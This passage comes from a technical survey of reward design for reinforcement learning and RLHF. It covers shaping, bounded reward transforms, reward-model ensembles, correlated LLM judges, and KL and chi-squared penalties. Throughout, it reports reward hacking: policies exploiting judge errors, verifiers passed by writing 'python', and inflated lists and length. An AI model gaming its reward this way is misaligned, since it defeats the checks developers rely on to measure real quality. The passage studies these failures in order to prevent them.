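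The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may never reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that a bad potential can lengthen training, and a developer with a fixed budget may have to stop before the agent recovers. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can hold even if the potential changes during training. But when the potential is learned during training, the rewards keep changing while the agent learns from them, which Müller and Kudenko acknowledge may hinder convergence.

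Potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best, so it makes reusing a rough hint across tasks less risky. This helps with advice such as "avoid obstacles", which will not suit every task equally well. Zhang and colleagues asked language models for general knowledge about two game environments, without naming a task, and turned the answers into potentials. One version had the model write the potential as code, another learned it from the model's preferences between recordings, and a third used goals that the model suggested. All three sped up learning on a range of later tasks.

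### Bonuses that a language model writes

Reward programs written by language models usually give plain bonuses, so they have no such guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write bonuses for agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After short trial runs, an automatic check reported likely faults, and Haiku revised the program up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

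| Task | No bonus | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room with lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |
| Key and door, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| Key and door, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

The first drafts helped on the two tasks where the agent rarely succeeded by itself and hurt on the other three. One draft for the larger key-and-door task gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as reaching the goal, which was worth 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other drafts contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

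A bad program tends to perform badly whatever the random seed. Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five programs and five seeds in the larger key-and-door task. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an interval from 66% to 100%, and the choice of seed accounted for almost none.

Much of the improvement in the table may come from better instructions rather than from revision. In a stricter comparison, the first prompt already described the environment fully and warned of common faults. With that prompt, first drafts from the newer Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% on the larger key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor. Revising drafts written from this fuller prompt made no statistically clear difference for any of the three language models tested.

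The automatic check could also make training worse. It treated high reward with low success as a sign of reward hacking, but the simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so it flagged reward hacking every time. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, agents trained this way scored 525, compared with 882 for agents trained equally long on the ordinary reward.

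### When there is no trusted reward

The theorem assumes that the designer already has a trusted reward $R$ for comparing policies. Without one, $R$ is zero and every policy has the same shaped return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the potential gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy. If the designer uses the model's score itself as the reward, the terms no longer cancel and the model's errors become part of the goal.

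The method cannot help a language model that receives one reward per answer. The prompt is the only state before the episode ends, so the bonus is $0 - \Phi(x)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt $x$.

### Flattening the top of the scale

When a learned score is the only reward, developers can still change how much each extra point is worth. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early version:

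$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ centres the reward. For helpfulness, the reference is about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the answer beats one with the reference score, so $u$ is the logarithm of that probability.

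Suppose the reward model estimates that one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL penalty of strength 1, optimising the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. Optimising the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. The reward model probably can't distinguish the two answers reliably, so most of the tenfold shift would reflect its errors.

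In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of one or more of the starting model's answers. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how much one extra point of raw score adds to the reward in each version.

| Rise in the centred score | Raw | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
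|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The log-sigmoid gives most weight to improving bad answers, while the sigmoid gives most to improving answers that score near the reference, where training begins. Both add little reward for raising an already high score. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model is least reliable at these high scores. Its preference for the policy's answers tracked the verdicts of another judge, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8, but poorly above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.4. Raising that score to 6 adds 4.6 to the raw reward but less than 0.2 to the sigmoid.

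They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and compared its performance on two benchmarks before and after training. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for both benchmarks. The win rates are adjusted for answer length, and MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
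| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked for slides on chips in aerospace, it strung technical and cosmic terms together into nonsense. Clipping the score at a ceiling tied to its running average did no better, probably because the average rises with the policy's scores and raises the ceiling. In separate runs, a fixed ceiling reduced the damage.

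The comparison somewhat overstates the sigmoid's benefit. The KL penalty was very weak, and a stronger one also improved results with the raw score. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so at an unchanged penalty strength it makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Their transformed reward still outperformed the raw score at every divergence. It also reduced two behaviours that the raw score had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

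In that study, neither centring nor the log-sigmoid helped on its own. Centring subtracts a constant from all the scores for a prompt, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The log-sigmoid needs a meaningful zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

The transformation also changes how several scores combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so one very high score makes up for a mediocre one. With log-sigmoid scores and a penalty strength of 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

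### What flattening cannot correct

Fu and colleagues report that their method did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training before quality falls. How much it helps also depends on the training algorithm. Very large rewards can destabilise the critic, PPO's second network. GRPO has no critic, and the sigmoid helped less there. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the raw score, but declined less with the sigmoid and ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B showed no lasting decline under GRPO with either reward, and finished slightly higher with the raw score, at 84% against 81%.

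GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably also undoes some of the flattening. If four answers have centred scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the last two differ by only 0.004 after the sigmoid, but dividing by the group's small standard deviation enlarges the gaps again. The top answer's advantage is then 0.92, compared with 1.34 for the raw scores.

GRPO gives the same advantages after any increasing transformation of a two-valued reward. Bounding a reward limits how much reward an error can receive, but the policy will still learn the error if it receives more than the alternatives. Egashira's verifiers gave rewards of 0 or 1, and the policy learned to write "python" instead of solving the problem. The robot in Robometer learned to open the wrong drawer, although the scores were also between 0 and 1.

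An increasing transformation also never changes which answer scores highest, so best-of-n sampling with a single reward model picks the same answer with or without it and over-optimises just as much. In training, the transformation can weaken a wrong preference but not reverse it. Suppose a reward model scores a bad answer 5 points above the reference and a good one 3 points above. Optimising the raw score with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the odds of the bad answer over the good one by 7.4. The log-sigmoid reduces that factor to 1.04, which still favours the bad answer.

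## Ensembles: whether several reward models err independently

A group of reward models, called an ensemble, may correct a mistake made by one of its members. Suppose one model scores a bad answer 5 and a good one 3, while two others score the bad answer 0 and the good one 3. The average score is then about 1.7 for the bad answer and 3 for the good one.

Averaging can also help when the errors are small. In the earlier example of choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the chosen answer's true reward and error both averaged 1.25. Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the chosen answer's average true reward to 1.58 and lowers its average error to 0.39. But if all four models make the same error on every answer, averaging them changes nothing.

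### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

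A single large overestimate can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit it. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one model does not overestimate the answer, but one mistakenly low score is enough to give a good answer a low reward. The third rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, which lowers an answer's reward when the models disagree about it.

The scores also need a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. If one model scores every response 10 points lower than the others do, the ensemble's minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

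In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived one formula that contains all three rules. They treat the models' scores as a probability distribution $p$ over the answer's reward, with a weight of $1/k$ on each score. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost for moving away from $p$:

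$$\tilde R = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \,\big\}$$

The solution follows the same steps as the one for the KL-penalised policy. Let $Q^* = p\,e^{-R/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-R/\beta}]$. The expression in braces then equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$, which is smallest when $Q = Q^*$. This leaves

$$\tilde R = -\beta \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

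When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for moving away from $p$ is too great and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives exactly the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

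Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. The variance is then 2.56.

| $\beta$ | Mean | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ | Formula | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.07 | 2.06 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.92 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 2.20 | −2.92 | −0.60 | −1 |

If all ten models score a second answer 1.5, the mean ranks the disputed answer higher, while the minimum ranks the second answer higher. The formula and the variance rule rank the disputed answer higher at $\beta = 10$ and the second answer higher at the lower values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance rule scores the disputed answer lower than any model did, because it assumes a normal distribution and these scores form two clusters. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, which provide too few scores to estimate the shape of the distribution.

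The formula doesn't determine how pessimistic to be. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, but the two can differ. With a KL penalty of 0.01, setting $\beta$ to the same value would give $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues reported results with that penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$. Even the direction of the adjustment can change, since a related Bayesian derivation without an adversary reverses the signs, so that disagreement raises the reward.

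### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same data. All five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed, which set the final layer's initial values and the order of the data.

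In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the mean, minimum and variance rules all raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The mean over-optimised with noisy labels, but the minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and variance rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Four or five reward models did better than three, with little difference between four and five.

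The policy seemed to exploit errors that the models didn't share. When it trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5 times, whereas under the variance rule it grew 20%. However, random label flips are a favourable test for ensembles, because each model may fit them differently. If human labellers consistently favoured long answers, all five models would probably learn that preference.

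Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used real human preferences to study where the differences between reward models come from. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the models differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

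On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they did not.

Reward models with the same pretraining shared more of their errors than models with different pretraining. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than an ordinary summary. Other models with the same pretraining scored the pick 1.96 points higher, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points higher. An ensemble of models with the same pretraining therefore corrects less of the overestimate than one with varied pretraining.

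The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries higher than an ordinary one. Each ensemble had five members. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation rather than the variance.

| Reward models | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
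| One | 85.3% | | | |

Pretraining the reward models differently mattered more than the choice of rule for combining their scores. The plain mean did best, except on summarization with the smallest reward models, whose scores may vary more. There, more cautious rules did slightly better.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles did not always prevent over-optimisation. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's average score for the summaries from −0.4 to −1.8 when the policy trained on a single reward model, and from −0.4 to −0.8 when it trained on the mean of five separately pretrained models. With the largest reward models and the weak penalty, the average score was 1.73 for a single model, 2.37 for the separately pretrained ensemble and 2.36 for the ensemble with shared pretraining, so different pretraining made almost no difference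 there.

### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies had departed from the human preference data, and found several that the ensemble did nothing to prevent.

For helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, both with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Summaries of Reddit posts roughly doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, but training amplified both far beyond anything in the data. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

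Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad but underestimate it far from the training data. If optimisation moves the policy there, all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and then none of the combining rules helps. In the example with ten scores, if the two outlying models had also given 3, every rule would have returned 3.

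Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if the reward models' errors average zero, the optimal policy for their mean approaches the optimal policy for the true reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, its effect remains. For example, under the KL-penalised objective with a penalty strength of 0.1, a shared bias of 0.5 in favour of lists multiplies the odds of a list by $e^5$, or about 150, however many models the ensemble has.

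### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of ten reward models takes about ten times as much memory and computing to run as a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the models' weights, which produces a single reward model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the full set of weights of model $i$. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually gives a poor network. It works for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because their weights stay close enough that interpolating between them gives a model at least as accurate as the same interpolation between the two networks' accuracies. To make the models differ, Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, the learning rate, other training settings and the checkpoint where fine-tuning began.

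"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" argues that averaging reward models' weights handles wrong labels better than averaging their scores. Each model memorises wrong labels in its own way. Averaging the weights keeps mostly the features that all the models learned, while averaging the scores preserves more of what each model memorised.

In summarization tests, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the measure the researchers treated as true preference. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the score from a separate control model and delayed its decline but did not prevent it.

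WARM requires models that share pretraining, so it can't use the separately pretrained models that helped Eisenstein and colleagues most. It keeps the features that all the models learned, so it also keeps any mistakes they share. And because WARM returns only one score, it doesn't show when the models disagree.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers, each producing its own score, and found less over-optimisation than with a single score. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a network into eight "experts", trains them on preference data and merges them back into one reward model. One expert processes every input and has 75% of the weight in the merger.

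In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the stronger versions of UMM-RM generally reached higher gold scores than WARM and all three combining rules, but their gold scores still declined after peaking. The runs also used very weak reward models. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model agreed with people only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best version of UMM-RM agreed 57.6% of the time. The ranking of methods may differ for more accurate reward models.

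### How many votes a panel is worth

Real ensembles fall between fully independent and identical errors, and a correlation coefficient measures where. Suppose each of $k$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

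The effective number of votes, $k_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent models whose average would be as reliable as the average of the ensemble's $k$ models. It equals $k$ when the correlation between the models' errors, $\rho$, is 0, and it equals 1 when $\rho$ is 1. For any positive $\rho$, it cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many models the ensemble has.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

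$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would provide only 2.6 effective votes, and five provide about 2. Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges had the same individual error rates on items of similar difficulty but erred independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
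|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member on only one task, by 0.2 points. Choosing the best member requires having the right answers, so a developer without them might still prefer the panel to a judge picked at random. On the main test, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the members had erred independently.

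Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature hardly affected the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel, except for one unstable method that closed 21% on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

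Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges are no longer the newest models, and the tests did not involve training. The result still weakens the common practice of checking a judge against other models. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a training judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of three frontier models, so their count would not include any mistake that all four made.

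### What disagreement cannot reveal

A developer might hope to spot bad scores by watching for disagreement. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, showed what this misses. Write judge $i$'s error on an answer as $e_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and the $u_i$ are independent of $c$ and of one another. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

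Disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores, does not depend on their shared error $c$. If four judges each have an error variance of 1 and share none of it, their average disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of their mean error is 0.25. If they share 90% of that variance, disagreement drops to 0.075 but the variance of the mean error rises to 0.925, so they agree more but are much less reliable as a group.

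No statistic computed from the scores alone can recover an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores lists one point too high, accurate judges would give the same scores if lists really were one point better. Everitt and colleagues' result on corrupted rewards rests on the same kind of argument.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can exploit the error that remains after averaging. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the average errors on $n$ candidate answers, with a mean of zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $t > 0$, $\mathbb{E}[e^{t z_j}]$ is at most $e^{t^2v/2}$. The largest of the $n$ terms $e^{t z_j}$ cannot exceed their sum, so

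$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j z_j\big] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. On average, the chosen answer's score therefore overstates its quality by at most this much, plus any constant the judges add to every answer to the prompt. The table gives the bound without that constant, in units of one judge's standard deviation.

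| Answers searched | One judge | Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | Nine judges, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.59 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 2.52 | 1.24 |

By this measure, nine correlated judges offer slightly less protection in a search over 1,000 answers than one judge does in a search over 16. The bound is loose, since in the earlier example with one judge and 16 answers, the chosen answer's average error was only 1.25. It also may not hold during reinforcement learning, where the policy adapts to the judges and can move towards answers with larger errors.

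In a test on 120 school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a very small model. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a right answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 10.8% for the minimum score and 7.5% for the best single judge. No rule was clearly better than the mean. Using all five judges beat using a single judge by an average of 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it reduced how much the scores overstated quality. Only 3% of the candidate answers were right, so these differences may not carry over to stronger models.

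### Adding an outside check

Developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels, tests or a simulator's measurements, to detect an error that all the judges share. For example, an exact check can reveal that an answer is wrong when every judge scores it highly, which comparing the judges with one another would not show.

If a check has random errors of its own with variance $\tau^2$, comparing the judges with it makes their shared error variance look $\tau^2$ larger than it is. Afrin and Shihab prove that using two checks can remove this distortion if the checks' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer measures each judge's error against both checks and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, so the checks' errors cancel on average.

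Two more language models may not meet that condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An exact verifier and a judge make a more credible pair, but few open-ended tasks have an exact verifier. Precise guarantees also need a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, their guarantee for the mathematics task was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

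Finding a particular shared mistake can take much less work. Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists had become more common by counting them in the policy's answers and in the preference data. A person would still have to read some of the answers to decide whether the lists had made them worse.

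## Conservative objectives: whether staying close to known behaviour protects

If every judge in a panel makes the same mistake, the developer can still try to keep the policy away from answers where mistakes are likely. A reward model tends to be most accurate on answers like the labelled ones it learned from, which the policy often wrote before reinforcement learning. A conservative objective penalises the policy for departing from familiar behaviour or for giving answers whose reward is uncertain. The ensemble penalties on disagreement do the latter.

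### The KL penalty and early stopping

The usual tool is a KL penalty, which can prevent a collapse in true reward. *Correlated Proxies* reports a language-model experiment in which a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

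Elsewhere the penalty has made no visible difference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and no penalty, when training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built on Qwen3-14B that gives its verdict without reasoning first. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward to a similar extent.

One possible reason is that the KL penalty is small for errors that are already common. Suppose the starting policy shows some behaviour in a share $q$ of its answers, and training makes it show that behaviour every time. If those answers keep their relative frequencies, each becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so the KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$. For the robot that already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, the divergence is about 2. At a penalty strength of 0.1, always opening the wrong drawer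 would incur a penalty of about 0.2, less than the 0.29 by which Robometer's score for that failure exceeded its average score.

A developer can also stop training before the true reward falls, but finding that point requires some measure of the true reward. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The models' win rates against their starting versions rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data was not the best one.

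### Unlimited reward from a tiny departure

How well a KL penalty works depends partly on how common extreme errors are in the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. The error is heavy-tailed if $P(X>t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}P(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $a>0$. If such errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies earn no more true reward than the starting policy.

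The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and makes answers with an error above $t$ appear with probability $c/t$. These answers contribute at least $c$ to the average error, however high the threshold. The cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

With heavy tails, $\log(1/P(X>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

The table uses $c=10$ and errors that follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a standard deviation of 1.73. The last column, $1.73\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, gives the largest average error a policy could reach at the same KL divergence if errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

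| Threshold | Answers above it | KL divergence | Average error | Largest average with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.04 |

If errors are independent of true reward, none of this gain is an increase in true reward. Setting $c$ to 20 would double the gain, and a high enough threshold would still make the divergence negligible.

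The penalty works much better when the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true reward $V$. The best policy weights each answer's original probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, where $U = V + X$ is the reward model's score. Because the two factors are independent, the error doesn't affect how strongly training selects for $V$, and the policy gets the same average true reward as it would under a perfect reward model with the same $\beta$. If $V$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this average is $1/\beta$, which is 2 at $\beta=0.5$ and 10 at $\beta=0.1$. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite, so no best policy exists.

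Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 ordinary answers looked roughly normal. They also searched for text strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and only 0.02 to the average reward. They could not search every possible string, but any reward with a fixed maximum rules out the catastrophe. Capping rewards has a drawback where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, since it would penalise a stock-trading agent no more for an enormous loss than for a large one.

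Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why true reward fell in the 2022 over-optimisation experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors in those experiments depended on the true reward. In one of their examples, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on mediocre answers, those within one unit of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet 99.8% of the answers that score above 4 are mediocre.

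### A penalty on large ratios

Several researchers have proposed replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. The difference shows up when comparing two policies that each change how often they give one type of answer.

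| Type of answer | Before | After | Ratio | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Rare | 0.01% | 2.8% | 280 | 0.13 | 7.8 |

The two changes produce the same KL divergence, but the change to the rare type produces a chi-squared divergence 31 times as large. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 5.6 for a ratio of 280, so it is not very sensitive to extreme ratios.

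Limiting the chi-squared divergence also rules out the heavy-tailed construction if the error has finite variance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average error by at most the error's original standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the earlier table, the policy with a threshold of 10,000 has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about 900,000.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta$ is

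$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(1 + \frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the starting policy's average reward, as long as no probability comes out negative. Probability now grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. Take the small model that gave contentless answers only 19 times in 174,760, and suppose a judge accepts all of those answers and nothing else. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty gives contentless answers 71% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty, it gives them 0.07% of the time.

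### A bound from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* gives a chi-squared penalty a more general justification. Its definition requires the proxy to have a correlation of $\rho > 0$ with the true reward across the situations and actions the starting policy produces. To obtain the bound, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. Call the rescaled proxy $P$ and the rescaled true reward $T$. Then

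$$P = \rho\,T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;W$$

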